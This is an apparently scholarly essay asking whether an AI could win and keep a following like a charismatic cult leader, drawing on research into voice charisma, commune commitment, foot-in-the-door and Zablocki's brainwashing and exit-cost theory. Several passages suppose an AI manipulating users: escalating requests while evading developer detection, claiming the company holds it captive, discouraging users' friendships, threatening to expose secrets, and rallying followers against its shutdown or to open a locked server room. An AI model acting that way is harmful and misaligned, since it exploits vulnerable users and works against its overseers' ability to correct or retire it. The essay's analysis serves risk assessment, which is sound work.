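Experimenters have tested mainly the outward signs of charisma. *Computational Charisma* (2023), a plan for building a charismatic AI, reviews the research on human speech. Listeners rate voices as more charismatic when they are louder, higher and faster and vary more in pitch. In one study it cites, politicians averaged 3.28 for charisma in campaign speeches but 2.90 in interviews. Charisma in this sense is therefore partly a performance, which a developer could copy. The developer would have to compromise, because listeners rate lower, steadier voices as more competent.

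Synthetic voices can have some of the same effects. *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* (2024) cites one study in which people thought synthetic voices were more truthful in a debating style than in a storytelling style. In another, a warmer voice made people expect better service from a robot. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) examined how female synthetic Mandarin voices could steer listeners' choices, including what to buy. Participants mentioned intonation most often when asked what had influenced them, and mentioned it about twice as often as tone. They also strongly disliked awkward pauses.

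These studies concern what Weber would have called influence; a pleasant voice, for example, may sell more shampoo. They did not test whether people would obey an order they disliked because of who gave it.

Research on robot preachers is more relevant to authority, and it gives less reason to think an AI could hold it. ZME Science's *Millions of users are turning to AI Jesus for guidance* reports studies suggesting that people feel less committed to their religion after watching an automated service, even in Japan, where they are more open to the idea. Joshua Jackson, a behavioural scientist who worked on the question, doubts that robots would be as convincing or inspiring as human clergy. But these results are only weak evidence about private AI gurus, because people at a service can compare the robot with priests they have known, while a man who has discussed his divorce with a chatbot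 every night for a month has no such comparison to make.

### Objections from the nature of the machine

Even if users attributed a gift to an AI, the gift might not give it authority, partly because an AI risks nothing, whereas a prophet can go to prison and a general can die in battle. But Weber did not make sacrifice a condition of charismatic authority, and Berg issued his commands while living comfortably out of public view. Followers might also believe that the AI faces deletion or retraining and admire it for speaking out anyway.

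An AI is also a product. Weber thought purely charismatic leaders despise regular income and live on gifts or plunder, though he admitted that this was often more an ideal than a fact. A monthly subscription is regular income, so charging one counts against an AI's claim to pure charisma. The best reply is that devotees can separate the AI from its seller, as pilgrims separate a saint from a shop that sells statues of him. An AI could encourage this by telling them that the company keeps it captive and dictates what it says, which would make its commercial origin part of its story of persecution.

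Contradictory copies of the AI are a more serious difficulty. Weber said that when two people claim charismatic authority over the same followers, only one can be right, and a contest between them has to settle which. A popular chatbot holds many conversations at once and tells different users different things. Each user sees only his own conversations, so he may never notice the contradictions. If he does, he can decide that his version is true and the others are corrupt, much as Knight rejected the rival Ramtha. Believers are also good at excusing a leader's inconsistencies. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society mentions Lifton's phrase for this habit, the "deification of idiosyncrasy". But if every user believes that his own copy is the true one, the AI has many separate devotees who disagree about what they should do for it, and it can't easily get them to act together.

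Updates cause similar trouble over time, since a new version may drop the old one's manner and deny that it ever had a mission. Human leaders also reverse themselves. The leader of Heaven's Gate, an American UFO religion, condemned suicide for years before teaching that members should leave their bodies behind, and 39 people died. But he chose the new doctrine himself and explained it to people who trusted him, whereas engineers change a chatbot from outside. Followers might stay loyal to the old version and campaign for its return. That would help an AI that wanted to avoid replacement, but once the company had switched it off, it could direct the campaign only if a copy was running elsewhere.

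The hardest objection to answer is that anyone can make a chatbot contradict itself. Walliss counts exposure as a fraud among the main crises of charismatic authority, and Di Mambro's props worked only while members thought the masters were real. A chatbot's user can ask it to argue against what it has just told him, and it will usually do so fluently and at once. Someone who badly wants a guru may never try this, and believers who heard about it could say that the sceptic had asked in bad faith. An AI could also defend the same mission whoever asked, which would make it a more convincing prophet but also much easier for its developer to catch.

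## Costly demands and growing commitment

A user can believe that a chatbot has an extraordinary gift without giving up anything. Some nineteenth-century religious communes made their members give up property, sex, alcohol or ordinary clothes. Several of the strictest lasted for generations, while many lenient ones collapsed within a few years. Sociologists, economists and psychologists have different explanations for why demanding more of members can help a group keep them. An AI could exploit some of the effects they describe far more easily than others.

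### Kanter's six mechanisms

The American sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, in *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), looked for practices that distinguished lasting communes from failed ones. She called them commitment mechanisms, meaning practices that tie a member's interests and identity to the group, and traced them to six processes:

- Sacrifice. Members give up something they value. The Shakers gave up sex.
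- Investment. Members put in property or labour that they can't take back. In 1818 the Harmony Society, a German religious commune then in Indiana, burned the book that recorded what each family had contributed.
- Renunciation. Members give up relationships that compete with the group. The Oneida Community in New York State broke up exclusive couples and treated all its adults as married to one another.
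- Communion. Members live, work and worship together. Families in Iowa's Amana Colonies ate in communal kitchens.
- Mortification. Members give up their pride and privacy. At Oneida, a member sat in silence while the others told him his faults.
- Surrender. Members hand over their judgement to a higher power. At Amana they took the utterances of certain inspired people as the word of God.

In Kanter's scheme, sacrifice and investment give members reasons to stay, renunciation and communion attach them to each other, and mortification and surrender make them accept the group's rules. She thought sacrifice worked because people who give up a lot to belong to a group justify it to themselves by valuing their membership.

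Her book *Commitment and Community* (1972) compared 30 American communes founded before the Civil War. Nine had lasted at least 25 years, her test of success, and these had generally used more of the mechanisms than the other 21. According to Talking About Organizations' *Commitment and Community*, she also looked at communes of her own time and found that "retreat" communes, whose members mainly wanted to escape from society, tended to fail. "Service" communes, which had some task in the outside world and chose their members more carefully, kept people's commitment for much longer.

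*Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) reviews the criticisms of her comparison. Jon Andelson pointed out that she counted mechanisms without knowing how strong each one was, and that she classed a commune as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any time. But a rule adopted in a commune's twentieth year can't explain how it survived the first nineteen. John Hall reanalysed her data and found that a shared ethnic background and a shared belief in otherworldly powers were closely related to commitment. All nine of the lasting communes were religious, and several consisted of German-speaking immigrants. Shared language and faith, as well as Shaker-style rules, may have held such people together.

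*Communal Groups/Religious Community*, Helen Rose Ebaugh's entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, describes how Catholic monasteries and women's orders relaxed their demands on members' daily lives as their membership fell rapidly. This is what Kanter's theory predicts. But women who might once have become nuns were gaining other careers in the same decades, so the orders might have shrunk anyway.

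### How a pointless demand can pay

In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone showed that rational people could benefit from belonging to a group with strange rules. He treated religion as a club good, something members produce and enjoy together, so each member's benefit depends on how much the others contribute. For example, a congregation is more enjoyable to belong to when its members sing heartily. The danger is free riders, who enjoy the singing but barely sing themselves.

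Suppose ten people form a commune, and each gets $10 worth of benefit a week for every hour the average member puts in. Nine of them put in ten hours each, and the tenth, Tom, puts in one. The average is 9.1 hours, so everyone gets $91, including Tom. Without him, the average would be ten hours and the others would get $100 each. They would like him to leave, but nobody can keep track of who does how much.

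So the commune requires everyone to wear a grey robe at all times. The nine seldom go out, and the robe bothers each of them only as much as losing $5 a week would. Tom sells cars in town, and the robe would cost him more in lost sales than the $91 he gets from the commune, so he leaves. The others now each get $100 less $5, or $95, which is $4 more than before, although the robe itself produces nothing and Tom has lost a group he liked. The rule can also be too strict. If the robe bothered the nine as much as losing $10, they would each end up with $90, which is $1 less than they had with Tom.

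The robe may also make those who stay work harder. A member who is no longer welcome at her tennis club has less to do outside the commune, so she may spend that time working for it instead.

Iannaccone and three colleagues (Oxford University Press, 2013) tested the idea in a laboratory, to exclude the ideology, unusual tastes and intense company that make real sects hard to interpret. Players could keep money or put it into a group fund, and they could choose to join groups in which the money they kept earned less. Free riders tended to avoid these groups. The players who joined had more reason to give to the group, because keeping their money earned them less. A useless cost can therefore increase cooperation even among people who share no beliefs.

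### Religious and secular communes

If that were the whole explanation, strict rules should help secular communes as much as religious ones. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this with records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They counted the taboos, rituals and other constraints each commune imposed, such as bans on alcohol or limits on contact with outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but the number of demands made no such difference among secular communes.

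This may be because members of a secular commune expect a rule to have a practical purpose. If they give up meat for their health, anyone who reads that meat is good for them can argue against the rule. That argument wouldn't refute a claim that God wants them to abstain. Religious communes can also offer what Stark and Bainbridge called compensators, such as a place in heaven, while secular communes have to make life inside better than life outside. Earlier figures fit both arguments. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a study of 143 communes between 1776 and 1900 in which 63% of the religious ones survived for ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones.

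Their own data on modern communes give less support to the idea that religion and costly demands help communes survive. They followed 454 communes from 1995 to 2000, and 85 of them disbanded. Of the religious communes, 86% survived, compared with 78% of the others. But in the 233 communes with complete data, the difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for other features, chiefly size, age and land ownership. Charging a fee to join or requiring members to share income made no clear difference either. About 83% of communes that required income sharing survived, compared with 84% of those that didn't.

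These results are weak evidence about high-demand groups, because the sample came from a directory that excluded groups that stopped members from leaving, and many strict communities were not listed in it. A joining fee is also a much smaller demand than lifelong celibacy. Rubin and colleagues surveyed 215 present-day communities and found that a community's decision-making structure mattered more to its success than any factor in the older theories. This is not surprising, because they measured success by asking how satisfied people were with the community's decision-making.

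### What a sacrifice does to the person who makes it

Even in the religious communes, the records can't show why demands and survival went together. In Iannaccone's account, a demand can work purely by screening, getting rid of Tom without changing anyone's beliefs.

Other researchers think of sacrifice as a signal. A member who fasts for a week shows the others that he is serious, because a person who didn't care would find the fast too unpleasant to go through with. The others can then trust him with money or secrets. In research summarised by PsyPost (2016), Eleanor Power concluded that people who take part in religious acts, from going to church to walking over hot coals, show others that they are willing to contribute to the community. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich pays more attention to what onlookers learn. If a man walks over coals for his god, a child who watches him has good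 reason to think he believes in that god, and may come to believe in it too.

Kanter thought that the sacrifice changes the member himself. Private rituals are some reason to agree with her, since a prayer said alone signals nothing to anyone. Sosis (2003), in *Why Aren't We All Hutterites?*, suggests that groups may require private rituals because performing a ritual helps to create and maintain belief, which then makes the group's other demands feel less burdensome.

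Screening would show an AI which users are already willing to do a great deal for it, but it would gain more such users only if the demands changed people. Commune records can't separate these effects because members chose their communes. Experiments on individuals can, because the experimenter randomly assigns who makes the sacrifice.

### Small requests, hard initiations and sunk costs

High-demand groups rarely ask for everything at once. *Taking the Pledge* (1987) describes commitment to Alcoholics Anonymous as a funnel, with demands that grow gradually as people invest more of themselves. Guests of the Unification Church also agreed first to dinner, then to a weekend, then to a week.

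Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) gave this technique its usual name, "foot-in-the-door". They telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked if five or six men could come and spend two hours going through their cupboards to list household products. About 22% of women who had received no earlier call agreed, compared with about 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days before. In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request, but 76% did if they had already accepted a tiny sign about safe driving. Even among those who had signed a petition to keep California beautiful, nearly half agreed. A different person made the second request, so the householders were not simply doing another favour for an acquaintance. Freedman and Fraser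 thought the householders had begun to see themselves as people who do that sort of thing.

The first commitment can be as small as a remark. *Commitment and Consistency* (Isenberg and Brauer, 2022) reports that people were more likely to give to charity if the person collecting donations first asked how they were and acknowledged their reply that they felt good.

Later experiments found much smaller effects. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the results in 1983, the average effect was small, and nearly half the studies had found no effect or the reverse. Making a small request first somewhat raises the chance, on average, that people will agree to a large one, but it doesn't do so reliably.

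Effort justification is the tendency to value something more because it was hard to get. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills (1959) recruited 63 female students for a discussion group about sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, some read mild words, and the rest read nothing. All then heard a deliberately tedious recording about the sexual behaviour of animals, which they thought was the group's discussion. The women who had read the obscene material rated the discussion and its participants clearly higher than the others did.

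Aronson and Mills explained this with the theory of cognitive dissonance, developed by Leon Festinger, who also studied a group whose prophecy had failed. People are uncomfortable when something they have done conflicts with something they believe, and they often change the belief. A woman who has embarrassed herself to join a boring group can feel better by deciding the group is interesting.

The largest recent test of dissonance theory did not support it. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after the experimenter stressed that they were free to refuse, and others wrote one without being given that choice. The theory predicts that the first group's opinions will shift more, since they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. The two groups'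 opinions did not differ significantly. People who argued against their own opinion ended up closer to the position they had defended than people who wrote about something neutral, so the writing seems to have had an effect, but dissonance may not be the reason. Nobody in this test went through an initiation, so it doesn't directly contradict Aronson and Mills, but it does make their explanation less secure. Their own experiment was also small, with only 21 women in each group.

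Past spending can also keep people committed, which is known as the sunk-cost effect. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) randomly charged buyers of a theatre's season tickets either full price or a discounted price. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although the money was gone either way. There was no clear difference in the second half. If the effect fades over a theatre season, a group can't rely on one large payment to hold a member for years and would have to keep asking for more. Taking his savings also leaves him with less to live on if he quits, and that deterrent doesn't fade.

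### Ritual and moving together

Shared ritual lets members make sacrifices in front of one another. In religious kibbutzim in Israel, men who took part more in communal prayer also cooperated more in an economic game. Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues (2013) studied a Hindu festival in Mauritius at which some worshippers pierce their skin and drag heavy carts to a temple. People who had just taken part in the ordeal gave more to the temple than people who had attended a collective prayer, and those who had only walked alongside the sufferers were generous too. But nobody assigned the worshippers to a ritual, so the more generous people may have chosen the harder one.

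Scott Wiltermuth and Chip Heath (2009) assigned groups of three to walk around a campus either in step or normally. The groups that walked in step cooperated better in a game afterwards. In further experiments, singing and moving in time to music had similar effects.

Many later studies agreed, but Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022) doubt that the movement itself is responsible. They found that most of the published studies had not prevented the experimenters' expectations from influencing the results, and that several replications with better controls had failed. They also described the procedure to people who had not taken part, and these people's guesses about how participants would feel closely matched the published findings. Participants might therefore feel closer because they expect moving together to have that effect. The ritual could still be useful to a group, since its members probably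 share the expectation.

It is less clear how well ritual works at a distance. In an experiment by Bronwyn Tarr and colleagues (2018), people in virtual reality felt closer to their computer-generated companions when everyone moved in time. But members of choirs and other music groups that had moved online during the pandemic told Grace Draper and Genevieve Dingle (2021) that the online sessions met their psychological needs less well than meeting in person had. Delays on video calls make it hard even to sing together. Neither study followed people for long enough to show whether online ritual keeps them in a group.

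### What an AI could demand

Of all these techniques, gradual escalation would suit an AI best. A human recruiter gets tired, forgets what he asked for last month and can work on only a few people at once. A chatbot with a memory could ask each of a million users for a slightly larger favour every week and record every answer. Suppose it made ten requests, half the users granted the first, and half of those who granted each request granted the next. About a thousand would grant the tenth. Even if the earlier requests had changed nobody and those thousand would have granted the tenth on the first day, the AI would have found them without alarming the rest with an outrageous request at the start. It would also have left millions of requests in the company's logs. Each might look harmless, but a developer who searched for the pattern could find it.

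Chatbots already use some of the language of commitment when people ask for advice about religion. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, told 20 models that a user had always belonged to one religion, or to none, and now felt drawn to another. One author then checked 28 of the answers for persuasive techniques listed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. Appeals to commitment and consistency appeared in 23 of the 28, more than any other technique. Some answers presented the new faith as a continuation of what the user already valued, and others suggested small first steps, such as reading a scripture or attending a service.

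This is thin evidence that chatbots could draw people into a following. The 28 answers included four for each score on a seven-point scale from strong discouragement to strong encouragement, so extreme answers were probably overrepresented, and 23 in 28 is not an estimate of how often chatbots do this. The category is also so broad that it includes advice a sensible friend would give, such as going to a service before converting. Some answers used the same techniques to argue against converting. The users were imaginary and each sent a single message, so the results can't show whether the advice would have influenced anybody. The models also weren't recruiting for a cause of their own. Nearly all of them discouraged people from joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, and one answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that the organisation had features of a "high-control" religious group.

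Large sacrifices are harder for an AI to use, because it often can't tell whether anyone has made them. Members of a commune can see who is wearing the robe, but if a chatbot tells a man to fast for three days or throw away his wedding ring, he can just say that he did. An AI could check things that happen online, such as a payment or a deleted account, and ask for photographs of the rest, though people can fake those. Without verification, a sacrifice is useless as a signal, because liars can claim to have made it. It could still deepen an honest user's commitment if Sosis is right about private ritual. The AI would then have some devoted followers mixed in with people who were playing along, and it might not be able to tell them apart until it asked for something that mattered.

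An AI has less need to check investment, since the user puts his time and confidences into the conversation itself. After a year he has told his companion about his divorce and his mother's illness, and he would have to start again with any other. People also confess easily when they think nobody will judge them, but for the same reason their confession probably falls short of what Kanter meant by mortification. A member at Oneida had to face people he lived with.

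The club model fits an AI's following least well. Tom's laziness made the commune worse for everybody else, but one user's lack of interest in a chatbot doesn't affect anyone else's conversations with it. If the chatbot required all its users to wear grey robes, it would lose many of them, and those who remained would get nothing in return. Costly demands would make sense only if the AI brought its users together in groups whose company they valued, like Ruth's nine friends on Sundays. A half-hearted member could then spoil the meetings, and a demand that drove him out could improve them.

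If the AI faked the other members, they would all attend every Sunday, and the AI wouldn't need to drive anyone out. But if Ruth found out, she would lose the company that had made her sacrifices worthwhile.

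## The cost of leaving: the revised brainwashing theory

Someone who has given a group her savings and dropped most of her old friends may grow unhappy but stay because she would have so little to go back to. Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist at Rutgers University, used brainwashing to explain why members stay. He argued from the late 1990s that it happens to people who are already members and makes some of them obey without supervision and dread leaving. If he was right, an AI that was bad at winning followers might still be good at keeping them, depending on what its users would expect to lose by giving it up.

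Zablocki had been visiting religious communes since the mid-1960s. *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith* (Allen, 1998) reports that he kept meeting members who lost weight and became too withdrawn to hold a conversation. At first he took this for a spiritual crisis. He changed his mind after reading Lifton and Schein, because members also described going without sleep and writing confessions that the group rejected as inadequate.

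### Obedience without supervision

Zablocki (2005) sets out the theory in eight definitions and twelve hypotheses, first published in 2001. He assumes that a charismatic leader can attract ordinary members without special techniques. In his theory, brainwashing is one way to turn some of them into deployable agents. Lofland and Stark had used "deployable agent" for any convert who acts for the group, but Zablocki reserved it for someone who obeys uncritically even when nobody is watching. Stephen Kent, a sociologist at the University of Alberta, similarly remarked that brainwashing is useful for keeping members, not for recruiting them.

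Groups want such people because supervision takes a lot of labour. Suppose a group sends 40 members to sell flowers in distant towns and needs 20 others to make sure they hand over the takings. If six full-time trainers could make the sellers so reliable that four supervisors were enough, the group would free 16 supervisors, a net gain of ten people. Zablocki thought brainwashing made sense only when it saved more resources than it used. He therefore expected some high-demand groups not to try it.

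The process resembles the one Lifton described in Chinese prisons, and Zablocki divided it into three phases:

1. Stripping. Leaders attack the member's old convictions and relationships until he is hungry for new ones.
2. Identification. He begins to imitate the group's convictions and to rely on it for comfort after periods of stress.
3. Symbolic death and rebirth. He comes to see the new convictions as his own and feels that he has become a new person.

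Throughout, the member confesses repeatedly, and the leaders alternate between harshness and approval. Zablocki predicted that this would produce "hyper credulity", a readiness to accept whatever the leader currently teaches, even if it contradicts last month's teaching. He also predicted "relational enmeshment", in which the member's self-esteem depends on belonging to the group. Each supports the other, because giving up old convictions is painful and only people who have done it themselves seem able to offer comfort.

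### The bribe and the bounded choice

An exit cost is anything a member expects to lose by leaving. Zablocki proposed measuring a member's total exit costs by the smallest bribe that would persuade her to leave. If she would leave for $10,000 this year but only for $100,000 next year, her exit costs have risen. He admitted that the costs of leaving a cult are mostly spiritual and emotional, and so harder to put in dollars. But he thought they could be measured with a questionnaire, as self-esteem already is.

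Whether a member stays depends on the loss she expects from leaving, which may be larger than the loss she would suffer. Zablocki compared such members to battered wives who stay because they overestimate what they would lose by leaving. He predicted that brainwashing raises the expected loss so much that the thought of expulsion causes panic. Once a member finds expulsion unbearable, it makes sense for her to do almost anything the group demands, in some cases even to kill herself.

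Janja Lalich, a sociologist who spent years in a political cult called the Democratic Workers Party, described a similar predicament as "bounded choice". Kent and Lindquist (2019), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, quote her view that a member's free will "has been restricted and distorted" but not taken away, so the member remains responsible for what she does. Lalich thought the restriction came from four things working together: the leader's authority, a belief system that promises to transcend ordinary life, the group's formal rules, and the informal pressure of its culture. They can close the group to contrary evidence. Zablocki's theory explains why a member has much to lose by refusing an order, and Lalich's also explains why the order may seem reasonable to her.

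### Anthony's objections

Zablocki's chapter appeared in a book that he had co-edited, and Dick Anthony, the critic who had accused Singer and Ofshe of treating converts as robots, answered it there in 103 pages. His main objections were these:

- The theory is an old one under a new name. The CIA had tried to wipe out people's loyalties by disorienting them and then to condition new loyalties into them, and it had failed. Anthony thought Zablocki's phases repeated that model.
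- It assumes that members act involuntarily. If brainwashing leaves people unable to leave, it must have destroyed their free will, and no observation could confirm or refute that.
- It has no objective measure. At a minimum, Anthony wrote, Zablocki should show that groups which try to control every part of members' lives lose fewer of them than other groups do, preferably with evidence that the members wanted to leave. Zablocki had acknowledged that there was no evidence of lower turnover.

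In his 2005 reply, Zablocki split Anthony's chapter into 98 propositions and checked whether each one disputed the theory, was relevant to it and was correct. By his count, none passed all three tests. This is a poor way to settle an argument, because Zablocki was judging his own critic's work and a sound objection may need several sentences. His answers on particular points are better.

He replied to the first objection that the CIA had tried to convert ordinary people, whereas his theory concerns people already committed to a group. The failure of the CIA's programme therefore doesn't refute it. But he also insisted that the theory doesn't depend on Lifton's and Schein's prison studies, so it has to rest mainly on fieldwork in religious groups.

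About a third of the 98 propositions concerned free will. Zablocki answered that he had claimed only that leaving becomes very difficult, as quitting is for a gambling addict. This seems right, because a person can freely choose to stay when she thinks leaving would be too hard, even if somebody else has deliberately made it harder.

He objected to the turnover test because a group can lose most of its newcomers and still have a stable, highly committed core. He wanted researchers to measure each person's exit costs before and after the process instead. That test is more suitable, but it has two problems. First, the bribe measures how much someone likes the group as well as how trapped she feels. A happily married man would want a fortune to leave his wife, even though he isn't trapped. Checking whether members want to leave, as Anthony suggested, would help separate the two. Second, exit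 costs rise for anyone who spends a few years in a group and makes friends there, whether or not she goes through the three phases. Researchers would need to compare members who went through the phases with similar members who had belonged just as long but had not.

### What researchers could test

Zablocki's version of the brainwashing theory can be tested, although *The Brainwashing Myth*, an essay by a scholar of religious studies, rejects brainwashing as an "untestable hypothesis". He defined brainwashing by what leaders attempt, whether or not it succeeds, so a researcher could establish that a group practises it before asking whether it works. The researcher could then check whether members who had gone through it wanted larger bribes than the comparison group, whether they still carried out unwelcome instructions months later when they thought nobody was checking, and whether the leaders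 had cut back on supervision. If none of these happened, the theory would be wrong.

Some of the other predictions would be harder to test. To tell uncritical obedience from ordinary agreement, Zablocki suggested watching what happens when a group's policy changes. Members who agree with their leader should change their minds before him as often as after him, whereas uncritical followers should always change just after he does. But people also follow a leader because he has given them good reasons, so the order of events can't show that they obeyed uncritically. To test the prediction that savings exceed costs, researchers would have to measure both in the same unit, such as hours of members' time, but Zablocki required only that they be able to rank each as higher or lower.

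Allen reports that David Bromley, a sociologist who had studied the Unification Church, also questioned how groups with such different origins and leaders could all have discovered the same technique at almost the same time. Zablocki wrote that the methods seem to come fairly intuitively to charismatic leaders, but he didn't explain why.

Nobody seems to have run the decisive tests. Zablocki's *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) presented brainwashing as only one of the things that can raise exit costs, and left a testable theory for future work. By 2001 he believed he had produced one. Yet in 2019 Kent and Lindquist were still urging social scientists to refine the concept and then design ways to measure it. They blamed the lack of progress on basic disagreements among researchers. Some used "brainwashing" for a programme that leaders run and others for the state of mind it is supposed to produce,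 and they disagreed about whether to trust former members. On whether to trust them, Kent and Lindquist cite a 1996 study in which Zablocki found that 105 ex-members gave answers as consistent as those of 176 believers. This gives some support to ex-members' accounts, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

Kent was involved in the dispute he was surveying. He had applied the concept of brainwashing to the Rehabilitation Project Force, a disciplinary programme within Scientology, and Lorne Dawson had accused him of prejudice and of wanting new legal restrictions on minority religions. Kent and Lindquist fairly object that Dawson attacked the research but declined to judge whether its factual claims were true. However, Kent's criteria for brainwashing include forcible confinement and physical coercion, neither of which Zablocki's theory requires. Even strong evidence from the Rehabilitation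 Project Force would therefore be of little use in judging what an AI could do by talking to people.

The two camps may disagree more about recruitment than about life inside closed groups. Barker, whose workshop figures did much to discredit the older theory, later interviewed a convicted terrorist whom others had groomed to be a suicide bomber. She concluded that social influences had controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree". This is one scholar's judgement of one person, but it is close to Zablocki's claim.

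### What one member would lose

Exit costs can be material, social or psychological. Clare, an imaginary member of a commune, has lived there for nine years and married there. She gave the commune the $60,000 she got for her flat, and she works unpaid in its bakery. She says it would take $200,000 to make her leave.

Part of that is material, because she would need somewhere to live and has no savings or references. Having nothing to live on is an exit cost, but the $60,000 itself is not, because she has lost it whether she stays or goes. If her sister offered her a spare room and a job, and Clare's price fell to $150,000, then the material cost was about $50,000.

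The social cost is that Clare would lose her husband, who intends to stay, and the other members, who would shun her. If he agreed to come too and her friends promised to keep in touch, her price for leaving might fall to $40,000. The remaining cost is psychological, because she suspects that people who leave are damned and doesn't know what she would do with her life if she were no longer saving the world.

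These sums depend on the order in which the costs disappear. Her husband's decision might make Clare doubt that leavers are damned, in which case part of the $110,000 by which he and her friends reduced her exit costs was a psychological cost. The sums also depend on what Clare knows. Her sister may have had the room ready for years, but a commune that stops letters can keep Clare from hearing about it, and so keep her exit costs high.

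Having a lot to lose by leaving is not enough to show that a member has been brainwashed. In 1998 Zablocki treated shunning, threats and the loss of property or parental rights as signs of brainwashing. But a rule that members must sign over their homes would make leaving hard even for someone who no longer believed the doctrine.

### Leaving a chatbot

A man who gives up a chatbot keeps his house, his job and his marriage, and no longer pays for the subscription. If he only talked to it, he loses almost nothing material. He would lose more if the AI also worked for him, for example by keeping his shop's accounts and dealing with his suppliers, though another system could probably take over. He would lose touch with few people unless the AI had introduced him to a circle like Ruth's.

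Leaving could be much harder for him psychologically, because he would expect to lose a confidant that knows his history. How hard depends partly on whether he could export that history to a rival product, so that he wouldn't have to explain his divorce again. If the company prevented this, every month of conversation would make leaving harder. A rival product helps only if he sees it as a substitute, and someone who believes that this one character has chosen him will not be consoled by another that has the same information about him. A friend who also knew about the divorce would make leaving easier, so an AI with the goal of keeping him would have a reason to discourage such friendships.

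The AI could raise the cost more crudely by threatening to reveal his secrets. But that would probably destroy the affection that had kept him there, and it would leave a record he could show the company or the police.

Zablocki's three phases would be difficult to carry out in a chat window. A commune member puts up with harsh criticism partly because the people around her have been through it too and will comfort her afterwards. A lone user whose chatbot started to shame him could close the application and open a friendlier one. But Zablocki's calculation favours the AI in other ways. Another thousand conversations would take it very little effort, and a follower who obeyed without supervision would be most valuable in places the AI can't see, such as a locked server room.

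Even if a chatbot can keep its users, it may not be able to command them. In Zablocki's theory, high exit costs produce obedience because the group can threaten to expel anyone who refuses. A chatbot usually can't make that threat credibly, since its company wants the subscription and the user can open a new account. It could act cold until the user complied, but then the user would have less to lose by leaving.

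The situation is different if the company plans to retire the chatbot, because the user will then lose his confidant unless somebody prevents it. The more he dreads that loss, the more reason he has to campaign against the shutdown, even if the AI never threatens him. His dread gives him no reason to open a locked door for the AI, unless he believes that this would help it survive.

Researchers could measure exit costs more easily among chatbot users than in a commune. They could ask users for the smallest payment they would accept to give up a chatbot for three months, then draw a price at random and pay it to everyone who had asked for that much or less, on condition that they stopped. People do best under these rules by answering honestly. If researchers also let a random half of the users move the chatbot's memories of them to a rival product, they could compare the two groups' prices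 to see how much of the exit cost came from losing those memories. Some people would ask for a lot simply because they enjoyed the chatbot or needed it for work, so researchers should also ask users whether they wished they could stop. Those who wished they could stop but still asked for a large payment would be the most worrying.

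## Why most members leave

Exit costs help to explain why some unhappy members stay, but most people who join a high-demand group leave it. More than 57,000 people joined the Children of God, later called The Family, in its first 25 years, after which it had about 3,000 adult members. Some of those adults had probably been born into the movement, since Barker (2014) notes in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* that by the 1990s it had many such members and almost no new converts. An AI that kept followers at the same rate would need to recruit about 20 people for every one it had after 25 years.

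### How long people stay

The Canadian psychiatrist Saul Levine studied hundreds of young people who had suddenly left home for intense groups. In *Radical Departures* (1984) he reported that more than 90% came back within two years. In Barker's workshop figures, roughly half the guests who joined the Unification Church for more than a week were still members two years later, which suggests a slower loss. The two studies covered different groups and may have counted joining differently, which could explain the gap. At either rate, a group that stopped recruiting would lose most of its members within a few years.

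In *Leaving Cults* (1987), the sociologist Stuart Wright compared 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, Hare Krishna or the Children of God with 45 who were still members. People tended to leave after spending time among outsiders or growing close to one other person in a way the group didn't control. Others left after seeing that the group was not changing the world as promised, or that its leaders didn't live by their own rules. A chatbot's user spends time among outsiders from the first day, and may well have a spouse or another close relationship that the chatbot doesn't control.

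Langone's (2005) survey of former members seems to show much longer memberships. Its 301 respondents had spent an average of 6.7 years in their groups. Six in ten had left without any outside intervention, and their groups had thrown out another 9%.

The difference is largely due to how the researchers found people. Barker started with everyone who came to a workshop and followed them over time, so her study included guests who joined for a month and went home. Langone looked for people who thought of themselves as former members, using a "snowball" method in which people already in a study lead the researcher to others. Someone who spent a month in a group in 1975 is unlikely to turn up in such a survey. Suppose 100 people join a group, 90 of them leave after six months and ten leave after ten years. Their average stay is about a year and a half. If a survey finds five of the ten but only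 three of the 90, its respondents' average stay will be more than six years.

The earlier survey by Conway, Siegelman and a colleague also used snowball sampling to find ex-members, who had stayed an average of only 2.7 years. Most had been deprogrammed, which cut their memberships short. Many had also joined movements that had only recently begun to recruit in the West, so few could have been members for ten years.

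### Relatives and strangers

Members with family in the group are much less likely to leave. Stark and Bainbridge studied a group that was certain the world was about to end and had grown mainly through kinship. Everton reports that 14% of the leaders' direct relatives quit, compared with 25% of people related only to those relatives, such as in-laws, and two-thirds of people with no relatives in the group.

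Selection may explain part of this, because a leader's brother probably had more say in the group than a stranger did, and may have shared its outlook before it existed. But the pattern also appears in voluntary organisations in general. Pamela Popielarz and Miller McPherson found in 1995 that these organisations lose members at their edges faster than those at their centres. Members at the edge have fewer ties inside the group and more outside it, so other groups compete for their time.

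Departures can also cause more departures. A Black pastor in Seattle spent a year visiting Black and white churches to find founding members for an interracial congregation, which opened with almost equal numbers of Black and white members. As it grew, a few of the white founders left because they felt like outsiders whom nobody listened to. The remaining white members now had fewer friends inside the church and more outside it, so they felt like outsiders too. Within three years, fewer than ten white members were left.

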